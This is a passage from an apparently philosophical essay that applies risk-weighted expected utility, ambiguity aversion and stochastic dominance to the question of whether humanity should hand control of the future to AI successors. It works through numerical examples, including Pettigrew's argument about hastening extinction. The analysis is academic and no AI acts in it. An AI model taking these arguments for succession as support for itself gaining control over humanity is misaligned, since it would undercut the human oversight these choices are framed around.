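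When failure is worth 0, the REU of handing over is r(p) multiplied by the value of success. A chooser hands over only if

$$r(p) > \frac{\text{value of Keep}}{\text{value of success}}$$

If r(p) = pᵏ, a higher k means more caution, and p must exceed the ratio on the right raised to the power 1/k. The table gives the chance of success that different choosers would require, depending on how many times better a successful handover would be than Keep.

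| Risk function | 10 times better | 100 times better | 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| p^1.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| p² | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| p³ | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Risk avoidance greatly raises the required chance of success, but a large enough prize lowers it again. Someone who expects a prize more than 100 times as good as Keep, as Bentham's Bulldog does, and puts the chance of success at 0.3 would hand the future to AI on every row of the table. To reject succession, an opponent who appeals to risk avoidance must therefore also dispute the size of the prize or use a far more cautious function than these.

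Under every function in the table, any chance of success, however small, is worth taking if the prize is large enough. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, so the chooser would still give up human control for a future more than a trillion times as good. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this willingness to risk great goods on very long odds "reckless". A chooser could avoid recklessness with a risk function that equals 0 for all sufficiently small probabilities, but would then refuse such long shots no matter how large the prize. A chooser could also avoid it by denying that value can grow without limit.

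Under this rule, improvements that add the same expected utility can also differ in value, depending on which outcomes they affect. Buchak compares an "existential lottery ticket", which makes a wonderful but unlikely outcome slightly more likely, with "existential insurance", which makes a terrible one slightly less likely. Suppose the terrible, neutral and wonderful outcomes are worth −100, 0 and 100, and the two extremes each have a probability of 0.1. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible outcome to the neutral one, or from the neutral one to the wonderful one, adds 1 to expected utility. With r(p) = p², the insurance adds 1.81 and the lottery ticket only 0.21. Handing over in the standard example resembles the lottery ticket, because Keep contains no disaster to insure against. If Keep did contain a disaster that AI control would prevent, the same cautious chooser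 could have a strong reason to hand over.

### A choice with no long run

Critics of REU argue that it makes little difference in practice. People face many risky decisions over a lifetime, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out, so even a risk-avoidant person should usually plan to take the option with the better average outcome. In the standard example, this can happen with only two bets. Suppose a planner with r(p) = p² decides for two civilisations whose handovers would succeed or fail independently. If both keep control, the total is 20. If both hand over, there is a 0.51 chance of at least one success and a 0.09 chance of two, so the REU is 0.51² × 100 + 0.09² × 100, or about 26.8. This is more than 20, so the planner would take the bet for both civilisations, despite refusing it for one alone.

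The main reason to take REU seriously here is that humanity has only one future to risk. Wilkinson shows in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the critics' argument fails for rare decisions with very high stakes. However many ordinary gambles lie ahead, some choices have stakes so high that those gambles can't make up for a loss. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and a leader's decision to start a war. Wilkinson does not discuss a permanent handover to AI, but it would have higher stakes than any of these.

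For people who care about how the whole universe goes, REU can make the decision depend on distant events that it doesn't affect. Suppose a distant civilisation has already handed over, with the same odds and prize as ours and an independent result. If we keep control, the total is 10 or 110, and the REU is 10 + 0.09 × 100 = 19. If we hand over as well, the REU is again about 26.8. So a p² chooser who would refuse the bet in an otherwise empty universe accepts it because of the other civilisation's bet. Counting only the difference that humanity makes would avoid this, but the chooser would then no longer simply want the best overall result, which was the original aim.

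### Paying not to know

REU maximisers can also face problems when they make decisions in stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences. An REU maximiser will sometimes even pay to avoid free information. Ahmed demonstrates this with the Allais lotteries in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, and a similar example about succession is easy to construct.

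Suppose the successors are equally likely to be modest or ambitious, and a test can reveal which. Modest successors would make a future worth 11 for certain. Ambitious ones would have a 0.35 chance of making a future worth 100 and would otherwise leave it empty. Keep is still worth 10. A chooser with r(p) = p² would hand over to successors known to be modest, since 11 is more than 10, and also to successors known to be ambitious, since 0.35² × 100 is 12.25. But without the test, handing over has a 0.675 chance of yielding at least 11 and a 0.175 chance of yielding 100. The REU of handing over is then 0.675² × 11 + 0.175² × 89, or about 7.7, so the chooser keeps control.

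This person would hand over after either test result, but refuses to do so without the test. They would give up as much as 2.3 units of value to prevent the test, because they know they would hand over after it. An expected utility maximiser would hand over with or without the test.

Buchak replies that accurate information can still be risky, because it might rationally lead a person to do something that turns out worse. Here, learning that the successors are ambitious would prompt a handover that might leave the future empty. She thinks that neither the earlier nor the later point of view is better, and that having different preferences at different times doesn't make the chooser inconsistent. The chooser also couldn't do better by planning to take the test and keep control anyway, because their later self would hand over control instead.

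Ahmed finds this unconvincing. The chooser knows in advance that they will be glad of the information whatever it is, so they must expect to be making a mistake in at least one of the two cases. They could also keep control after the test, even if they foresee that they won't. He compares the chooser to a man who would like one glass of wine but drinks none, because he knows the first glass will make him want a second. The man's weakness of will deprives him of a drink he could have had, and Ahmed thinks REU makes the chooser lose out in the same way.

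This objection is serious, especially for a civilisation that hopes to decide about AI by testing it, but it applies only to some tests. If a test could show for certain whether a handover would succeed, the p² chooser could hand over if the result was positive and keep control otherwise. In the standard example, that plan has an REU of 10 + 0.09 × 90 = 18.1, compared with 10 for keeping control untested. The test is therefore worth 8.1 to this chooser and only 7 to an expected utility maximiser, whose score rises from 30 to 37. The objection applies to tests that replace one gamble with another that is just attractive enough to accept.

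Planning ahead solves a related problem. The philosopher James Joyce imagined Jacob, who uses r(p) = p² and meets two bookmakers. The first offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. The second offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers each offer separately, he will pay only 9 cents for the bet and wants 51 cents to sell it, so he rejects both offers and misses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak answers that someone who knows about both offers will plan to accept them together. If Jacob doesn't know that the second is coming, he is unlucky to miss the profit, not irrational. A civilisation using her rule would also have to assess a handover as part of a plan that includes the later choices it expects to face.

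### Changing the outcomes instead

Some defenders of expected utility say that people with the Allais preferences have described the outcomes too crudely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because one also regrets the choice. If that outcome gets a lower utility, preferring both A and C is consistent with expected utility.

The same move is possible with succession. An empty future that humanity brought about by gambling might be worse than one caused by an asteroid. In the standard example, an expected utility maximiser keeps control only if the self-inflicted version is worth less than about −29. Regret can't explain a value that low, because nobody would be left to feel it. The explanation would have to lie in the history itself, such as the betrayal of earlier generations.

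Someone who believes in that kind of tragedy has good reason to change the number. But another person might think all empty futures are equally bad and still be unwilling to risk one. Giving this person a value of −29 would predict the right choice for the wrong reason, as with Bob and his second $50. Buchak rejects redescription as a general reply. Without limits on it, theorists could make almost any pattern of choices fit expected utility, and the theory would rule out very little.

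### Whether the safe option is safe

The Allais preferences depend on the million being a sure thing. But Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that a person with a million dollars can still fall ill, lose it all or have a miserable life, so the money is itself a gamble over how life will go. An expected utility maximiser can replace such a gamble with its average utility and get the same answer, but an REU maximiser can't. Suppose an option is equally likely to yield a utility of 0, 1 or 2. With r(p) = p², its REU is 5/9. Replacing the 0 and the 1 with a single outcome, worth the REU of a coin toss between them, lowers it to 4/9. Buchak accepts that one must therefore apply the rule to fully described final outcomes.

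Thoma and Weisberg tried this with the Allais choices. They replaced each sum of money with a bell curve of possible lives, with the earlier utilities as the means and a standard deviation of 0.2. The p² chooser then preferred B (about 0.900) to A (about 0.887) and still preferred C to D, a pair of preferences that an expected utility maximiser could also have. To recover the usual Allais preferences, they had to assume either much less uncertainty about life or a very particular risk function.

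Buchak replied that a bell curve is the wrong shape, because a million dollars mostly protects against the worst lives. With lopsided curves and a smaller gap between the values of $1 million and $5 million, she recovered the Allais preferences for r(p) = p². She also argued that people answering a thought experiment take the million to be a sure good, as instructed, and that if this would be a mistake in real life, they are misapplying sound reasoning.

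That defence may save the theory, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use it to argue against succession. Nobody can guarantee a human future worth exactly 10. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 2 or 18, and a successful handover is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. The averages are unchanged. With r(p) = p², Keep scores 2 + 0.25 × 16 = 6 and Hand over scores 0.09 × 50 + 0.0225 × 100 = 6.75, so the risk-avoidant chooser now hands over. Much of Keep's earlier advantage came from treating its value as certain.

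Thoma and Weisberg also consider p² extremely cautious. Someone with that risk function who values each dollar equally would turn down a coin flip that either loses $100 or wins $299. The milder function p^1.5 gives Hand over a score of about 16 in the original example, well above Keep's 10.

### Weighting outcomes by how good they are

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree that expected utility is too strict but think REU is the wrong replacement. They defend a principle called Betweenness, which requires anyone who is indifferent between two options to find a random choice between them just as good as either one. REU maximisers violate it. If Keep were worth 9, the p² chooser would be indifferent between Keep and Hand over. But letting a fair coin decide would give a 0.65 chance of at least 9 and a 0.15 chance of 100, with an REU of only about 5.9, so the chooser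 would give up a good deal to avoid the coin.

They also object that an REU maximiser has to use the same risk function for loose change as for millions of dollars. They prefer weighted-linear utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is, not on its rank among the possible outcomes. The rule multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight, then uses the results to average the utilities. In the standard example, this rule favours Keep if an empty future has more than about 3.9 times the weight of a successful handover. If the weights fall quickly enough as outcomes improve, no prize is large enough to justify the gamble.

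This approach also resolves the worry about the $299 bet. A person could weight losing $100 and winning $299 nearly equally, and so accept the coin toss, while giving an empty future many times the weight of a magnificent one.

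## When human-led and AI-led futures can both go badly wrong

A human future could turn out worse than nothing, for instance under a tyranny that never ends, though the standard example treats human control as safe. Once the value of Keep can fall below zero, a chooser who gives extra weight to bad outcomes has to compare how likely terrible outcomes are under each option, and they may be no less likely under human control.

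### A cautious case for extinction

The best-known argument of this kind is about human extinction, not AI. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, challenged longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and improving the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that this work does more good on average than anything else. Pettigrew accepted their way of measuring good and asked what follows if a donor is risk-avoidant.

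The donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. There are four possible futures, and value is measured in years of human life at a level of extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
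|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity lasts long at a mediocre level, or less long at a higher one | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | 10 billion people live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

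A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures adjust in proportion to their existing values. Lowering the probability of extinction therefore makes the miserable future slightly more likely, as well as the happy one.

For an expected utility maximiser this hardly matters, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one and just as far from zero. The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value, and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about as much. But Pettigrew found that under REU, if r(p) = pᵏ and k is above 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

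The weights at k = 1.5 explain the reversal. The happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000, raised to the power 1.5, gives it a weight of about 0.3 in 10 million. The miserable future gets the weight left over after all the better outcomes, which is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 1.5 in 10 million. So the miserable future has a hundredth of the happy future's probability but about five times its weight. The middling future counts somewhat in favor of survival, but not enough to make up the difference.

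Moderate caution is enough to get this result. With Pettigrew's numbers, the order flips at a k of about 1.4. Someone with k = 1.5 would take 36 of some good for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing, a choice many people would find sensible. Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will think the argument shows that one of its premises is false, and he stays neutral on whether they are right.

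When k is 1.5 or more, the ranking also holds whatever the starting probability of extinction. Pettigrew also let both charities spend part of the money on improving any future humanity has, which in effect doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by some number n. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon ranks higher as n rises. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks first when n is 9.

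The ranking is much more sensitive to the starting probability of the miserable future. If that probability were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would rank first at both k = 1.5 and k = 2. It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities.

### Two catastrophic tails

None of Pettigrew's options puts AI in control, but the reasoning carries over to succession. Suppose that Keep and Hand over both have a catastrophic tail, meaning a small probability of a future far worse than an empty one:

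| | Terrible future (−50) | Empty future (0) | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 (worth 20) |
| Hand over | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.3 (worth 100) |

Here a handover is more than twice as likely as human control to leave the future empty, but only half as likely to make it terrible. Its expected utility is 27.5, against 7 for Keep. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Keep: −50 + 0.9² × 50 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.3
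- Hand over: −50 + 0.95² × 50 + 0.3² × 100 = 4.1

So the risk-avoidant chooser, who kept control in the standard example, now gives it up. If we swap the two chances of a terrible future, Keep has a 0.05 chance and Hand over has a 0.1 chance, with the chances of an empty future adjusted so that each option's probabilities still sum to 1. Keep then scores 2.3 and Hand over scores −0.5, so the same chooser keeps control. An expected utility maximiser hands over in both versions, because Hand over has an expected utility of 27.5 against 7 for Keep in the first, and 25 against 9.5 in the second.

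The good futures have little influence on the cautious chooser's decision. Keep's 0.6 chance of 20 adds 7.2 to its score, and Hand over's 0.3 chance of 100 adds 9, an advantage of only 1.8. A terrible future subtracts 9.5 if its probability is 0.1 and 4.9 if its probability is 0.05. This difference of 4.6 is larger than Hand over's advantage, so the option with the lower chance of a terrible future wins. Hand over can still win if its chance is only slightly higher than Keep's. If Keep has a 0.05 chance of a terrible future, the cautious chooser will hand over as long as the successors' chance of producing one is below about 0.07.

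The size of the disaster matters too. Both terrible futures are worth −50 in the table, but if successors could make a good future five times as good as a human one, they might also make a bad future five times as bad. At −250, a 0.05 chance of disaster would lower Hand over's score to about −15, far below Keep's −2.3. The cautious chooser switches back to Keep once the successors' terrible future is worse than about −116. Anyone who favors succession because of its enormous scale therefore has to explain why that scale would apply only to the good outcomes.

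A guaranteed empty future, which corresponds to Pettigrew's Quiet End Foundation, scores 0. The p² chooser therefore prefers it to Keep in the first version and to Hand over in the second. In the second version, this chooser would rather leave the world to machines that certainly feel nothing, with nobody else around, than to machines that might flourish or suffer. Maximin ranks the empty future above both options in both versions, because 0 is better than −50.

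### Where the worst futures might come from

In Pettigrew's miserable future, people might be enslaved to a small oligarchy. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) lists permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty among the threats that could make a long human future miserable. Longtermists reply that human lives have improved greatly over the past thousand years and will probably go on improving. Pettigrew accepts the trend for humans but points out that the average welfare of livestock has plummeted over the past few centuries, while their numbers have soared. The record is therefore encouraging only for beings who have some power over how others treat them.

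Digital minds could easily end up being treated as badly as livestock. They might be useful, numerous and easy to copy, and people who profited from their work would have a motive to doubt that they could suffer. If they came to vastly outnumber humans, their treatment would matter far more than anything that happened to humans. This danger is part of the catastrophic tail for Keep as much as for Hand over, because humans can create digital minds without giving them any control.

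AI successors would be digital themselves, but that is only weak evidence that they would treat digital minds better than humans would, since humans are animals and still run factory farms. A ruling AI could run millions of simpler minds as tools and care as little about them as people do about egg-laying hens.

How bad an AI-led future would be also depends on how the successors' values are wrong. Successors indifferent to everyone's welfare might well leave the future empty, and would make it terrible only if suffering minds happened to be useful to them. Hostile successors, which wanted some beings to suffer as a punishment or a threat, would be far worse, although their makers would have little reason to build them. Successors might also care a great deal about other minds but be badly mistaken about what is good for those minds, and they would then create many of them.

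Many opponents of succession argue that AI would probably not share human values. In the example, that mostly makes an empty future likely, which the 0.65 already takes into account. An opponent needs evidence about the much smaller chance of a terrible future to change the p² chooser's decision. This chooser gives the worst outcome almost double its probability when that probability is small, so 0.05 counts as 0.0975 and 0.01 as 0.0199. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate such chances for either kind of future, so people could easily reach the conclusion they prefer by imagining one side's disasters more vividly than the other's.

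### Changing the scale of value

Pettigrew's model counts only human pleasure and pain. He argues that keeping his decision rule but also counting animals and artificial minds wouldn't avoid his result, because a long future could contain more suffering minds as well as more happy ones. If the value of extinction stays the same while the good futures get better and the bad ones get worse, the case for the Quiet End Foundation gets stronger.

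Art, science and philosophy are more promising because they might make the best future better without making the worst one worse. A happy civilisation would produce them, while a miserable one would contain no opposite bad of equal weight. Pettigrew calculates that at k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund would be the preferred option if such goods made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At k = 1.6, even eight times as valuable would not be enough.

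Other people think the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, whatever they do, which would make even the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew replies that intelligent beings matter because of what they can do, such as loving one another and creating things, and in the miserable future they never do these things. If intelligence were good in itself, even without feeling, a galaxy of intelligent machines that felt nothing would no longer be an empty future, and handing the future to AI would look much safer.

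Pettigrew also considers a duty to earlier generations, who worked and sacrificed on the understanding that humanity would go on. He thinks they wanted it to go on in a way they would consider good, so the duty wouldn't forbid ending humanity to avoid universal misery. Someone who defends a handover to AI could give a similar reply to the charge that it betrays our ancestors.

His model also assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. With his other numbers unchanged, the order reverses at k = 1.5 if the miserable future is less than about two-fifths as bad as the happy one is good. At k = 2, the miserable future would have to be only about a tenth as bad for the order to reverse. Anyone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness will want to count the miserable future as worse than the happy one is good.

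### Reducing the danger directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept for the sake of argument that significant caution is right, but deny that it supports extinction. Someone who fears a long miserable future can instead work against totalitarianism or factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, any given cut in the probability of a miserable future is better if that probability moves to a middling or happy future than if it moves to extinction.

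They also doubt that hastening extinction would make misery less likely. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects it to fail, because it would require everyone to comply and no accidental pregnancies. The more realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as preparing for nuclear war or rushing to build advanced AI. If one of those failed to kill everyone, the survivors might suffer the misery it was meant to prevent, either in a ruined world or under machines that had taken power.

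The first of these replies works for succession too. In the first version of the two-tailed example, caution favoured handing over because Keep had a 0.1 chance of a terrible future. If reforms under human control cut that chance to 0.03 and the other 0.07 went to an empty future, Keep would score about 4.2 and narrowly beat Hand over's 4.1. If the freed probability went to a good human future instead, cutting the chance to 0.045 would be enough. Research that makes AI successors less likely to cause suffering would improve Hand over in the same way. A cautious person may therefore learn more from the example about which part of each option to work on than about which option to take.

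Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found a stranger problem in the cautious case for extinction. Suppose the civilisations on our planet and a neighbouring one will share the same fate, with a 0.7 chance of utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 0.3 chance of dystopia, worth −100 per planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether a technology with an even chance of working will let it reach the other planet and end both civilisations. A p² chooser prefers two extinct planets, worth 0, to leaving both civilisations alone, which scores −4, so one might expect this chooser to wait for the chance to end both.

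But ending only our civilisation now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets end up empty, and this cuts the weight of utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12 but the weight of dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. The chooser therefore turns down a free chance to prevent a gamble they consider too dangerous to allow. Buchak defends avoiding information on the grounds that it can mislead, but that defence doesn't apply here, because waiting for a new ability can't mislead anyone. The problem comes from REU itself and would arise just as easily if the gambles were handovers.

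### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Advocates of expected utility have another reply, which doesn't require rejecting risk avoidance. Tarsney (2018) showed in *Exceeding Expectations* that uncertainty about things a chooser can't affect may make the option with the higher expected value better under every reasonable attitude to risk.

The result relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits taking a dominated option, and REU forbids it. In the two-tailed example, neither Keep nor Hand over dominates the other when the two are considered alone, because Keep is more likely to reach 20 and Hand over is more likely to reach 100.

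But people who care about the total value in the universe should also count whatever exists elsewhere, and they don't know how much that is. Tarsney explains the effect of this uncertainty with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. For any target total, the gamble helps if the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if the rest of the universe is at the target, or less than one life above it, and the gamble fails. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the uncertainty is so spread out that neighbouring totals are almost equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every target and therefore dominates doing nothing.

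Tarsney's theorem can be used to check this for succession. In the swapped version of the example, where the p² chooser kept control, Hand over has a 0.3 higher chance of reaching each level between 20 and 100, an advantage of 0.3 × 80 = 24. Its chance is 0.3 lower for each level between 0 and 20, a disadvantage of 6, and 0.05 lower for each level between −50 and 0, a disadvantage of 2.5. The advantage is about 2.8 times the total disadvantage of 8.5. The gap between the best and worst outcomes is 150. According to the theorem, Hand over dominates if the probability densities of any two background totals within 150 of each other differ by less than that factor of about 2.8.

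A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially, meets this condition if its scale is at least 145. Half of its probability then lies within about 100 of the centre. So someone whose uncertainty about the rest of the universe is roughly as large as the value of a successful handover should hand over, however risk-avoidant they are. A scale of 75 is enough for the standard example, even though Keep is perfectly safe there. The same theorem defends the Happy Future Fund against Pettigrew's argument if the scale is about 4 × 10¹⁸, a little under half the value of his long happy future.

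Tarsney thinks that our uncertainty about the universe is very large. Nobody knows an upper limit on its size, if it is finite, and nobody knows how many of its galaxies contain beings who matter or whether their lives are good on average. The probability distribution over total value must also have heavy tails. An ordinary bell curve is not enough, because its tails thin out ever faster, so at some extremely low totals the option with the smaller chance of disaster would still be better. Tarsney answers that anyone who gives some credence to a heavy-tailed distribution has heavy tails overall, because the heaviest tail dominates the mixture far from the centre.

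Heavy tails can also be a problem for expected utility. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the value of the future may have no average. The Pasadena game is an example of a gamble with no average. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The contributions to the average are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and their sum depends on the order you add them in. If every real option is like this, expected value theory can't rank any of them. Wilkinson considers whether this is an argument for being sensitive to risk, but prefers to extend expected value theory. Dominance can sometimes rank options that have no average. Tarsney illustrates the gamble with two lives using a distribution that has no average, and the gamble still dominates doing nothing.

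The result doesn't require people to accept gambles with a very small chance of winning. Tarsney compares two gambles that each have a 0.5 chance of causing one death, when the chooser is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of its centre. If the prize is two lives, the gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing once the chance of winning exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing at just over 0.252. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the first threshold is 0.00025 and the second is about 0.003, twelve times as high. Between the two thresholds, Tarsney's proposal permits either choice. People may therefore refuse a handover with a minute chance of an astronomical prize, but a 0.3 chance is far too large to refuse for this reason.

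Someone who cares only about what happens to humanity and its successors can still refuse, because for them there is no background and the theorem doesn't apply. Tarsney notes that the result requires giving total value some weight, but not caring about it exclusively. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the rest of the universe contains nothing of value can also refuse. In those cases the total is just what our own civilisation produces, so Keep still gives a better chance of reaching 10 or 20.

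The theorem also assumes that the background is independent of the gamble's outcome, which is doubtful for succession. If machines can't be conscious, our handover would leave an empty future, and so would every handover by other civilisations. In the earlier example, a distant civilisation has already made the standard bet. When its result was independent of ours, the p² chooser preferred to hand over, by about 26.8 to 19. If both handovers must succeed or fail together, handing over yields a 0.3 chance of 200 and scores 18. Keeping control still scores 19, so the chooser now prefers to keep control.

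## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Risk-weighted expected utility gives extra weight to worse outcomes, but it still requires a probability for each outcome. The 0.3 in the standard example is made up, and someone who thinks the evidence fits any chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5 has no single number to put into the formula. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for this situation, most of them in response to a puzzle about coloured balls.

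### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people violate the axioms of expected utility and have no wish to follow them. The best known involves an urn that, in EconPort's description, holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a player can bet on it in four ways:

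| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that 30 balls are red and there may be no black balls. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win.

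No single assignment of probabilities can produce both preferences. Anyone who prefers red to black must think red more likely than black. The other two bets both win on yellow, so anyone who prefers "black or yellow" must think black more likely than red. Like the Allais preferences, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle, but a risk function can't explain them. When two bets offer the same prize, someone who maximizes risk-weighted expected utility never prefers the one less likely to win, so red would still have to be both more and less likely than black. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, although the choices are deliberate and orderly.

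### Maxmin expected utility

A chooser who can't settle on one probability assignment can work with a credal set, which contains every assignment that fits the evidence. For the urn, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 in every assignment, black has anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave a foundation for choosing with such a set. The chooser calculates an option's expected utility under every assignment P in the credal set C and values the option at the lowest result:

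$$V = \min_{P \in C} EU_P$$

If we count each dollar as one unit of utility, a bet on red is worth 33.3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because there might be no black balls. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 33.3, because all 60 non-red balls might be black, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 66.7. These values give both of the usual preferences, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

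Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Several are familiar from expected utility: the chooser can compare any two options, comparisons are transitive, tiny changes to an option don't make its ranking jump, and an option that does better in every state is better. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. If a chooser is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 under maxmin, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, so the mixture is worth 33.3.

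Expected utility theory rules this out with its independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same third option into two others never changes how they rank. Bets on black and yellow start out equal, but mixing each half and half with a bet on yellow turns the black bet into the coin toss, worth 33.3, and leaves the yellow bet unchanged, worth 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weakened the axiom to certainty-independence, which applies only when the third option gives the same result in every state. Mixing in a constant payment provides no hedge, because it pays no more when the mix of balls is unfavorable.

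In the standard example, the chance of success ranges from 0.05 to 0.5, so Hand over's expected utility ranges from 5 to 50. Because 5 is less than Keep's 10, a maxmin chooser keeps control. Unlike a maximin chooser, a maxmin chooser would hand over if the evidence ruled out chances of success of 0.1 or less, or if success were worth more than 200. But if the credal set includes a zero chance of success, Hand over's lowest expected utility is 0 however much success is worth, and a maxmin chooser refuses, as a maximin chooser would. Anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious at all will find it hard to exclude zero from the set.

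### Giving optimistic estimates some weight

Buchak describes a softer rule, which mixes the lowest and highest expected utilities:

$$V = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{lowest } EU + \alpha \times \text{highest } EU$$

An alpha of 0 gives maxmin, and any alpha below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse. Some writers put alpha on the lowest value instead, which reverses its meaning. Hand over is worth 5 + 45α, so the chooser hands over if alpha exceeds one ninth. A chooser with an alpha of 0.2 gives the most pessimistic estimate four times the weight of the most optimistic one and still values Hand over at 14.

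Ellsberg's urn illustrates why an alpha of one ninth amounts to near-total ambiguity aversion. A chooser with that alpha would value a bet on black the same as a bet with a known chance of winning of about 7.4%. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured people's attitudes with similar comparisons, by finding the known chance of drawing a red ball at which subjects were indifferent between risky and uncertain bets. To refuse the handover under this rule, a person would have to prefer a known 8% chance of winning to a bet on a colour that might make up two thirds of the urn.

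The result depends heavily on the highest probability in the range. If the chance of success lay between 0.01 and 0.2, the expected utility of Hand over would run from 1 to 20, and alpha would have to exceed about 0.47. Almost any ambiguity-averse chooser would then keep control. An opponent of succession who uses this rule would therefore gain more by showing that the optimistic estimates are too high than by defending extreme caution.

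In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a "smooth" model, which takes every assignment into account and not only the extremes. The chooser gives each assignment a weight μ for how plausible it is, passes its expected utility through a function φ, and adds up the results:

$$V = \mu_1 \varphi(EU_1) + \mu_2 \varphi(EU_2) + \dots + \mu_n \varphi(EU_n)$$

For an ambiguity-averse chooser, φ is concave, so gains in expected utility matter less when expected utility is already high. Suppose the chance of success is either 0.05 or 0.5, and both are equally plausible. Handing over is then as good as a certain utility of 27.5 if φ is a straight line, 21.7 if it is a square root, and 15.8 if it is a logarithm. It is worse than Keep, which has a utility of 10, if φ(x) = −1/x, which gives about 9.1. But for someone with that function, raising expected utility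 from 5 to 10 matters as much as raising it from 10 to infinity.

The smooth model is also awkward for people who think the evidence doesn't support any particular probability of success. They would have to say how plausible each possible probability is, and they may have no better basis for that than for choosing a single probability.

### Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance

Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance are independent, so someone can have both. Buchak combines them by calculating risk-weighted expected utility under each probability assignment and then taking a weighted average of the lowest and highest results.

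Two moderate attitudes can together lead a chooser to reject a bet that they would accept with either attitude alone. A chooser with an alpha of 0.25 who otherwise uses expected utility values Hand over at about 16. So does a risk-avoidant chooser with r(p) = p^1.5 who is sure that the chance of success is 0.3. A chooser with both that alpha and that risk function values Hand over at about 9.7 over the range from 0.05 to 0.5, and so keeps control. This is a better argument against the handover than maxmin, because it doesn't require an extreme attitude to either risk or ambiguity.

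The two attitudes also respond differently to evidence. Suppose research narrowed the range for the chance of success from 0.05–0.5 to 0.11–0.15. This would be mostly bad news, because it would rule out all the higher chances. Yet a maxmin chooser would now hand over control, because the lowest expected utility would rise from 5 to 11. A chooser who knew the probability and used r(p) = p² would keep control anywhere in the new range, because handing over would require a chance of about 0.32.

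Buchak thinks people can hope to converge on probabilities as they weigh the evidence, but sees little hope that they will converge on a single attitude to risk. Disagreements about succession that come only from ambiguity should therefore be easier to settle than those that come from different attitudes to risk.

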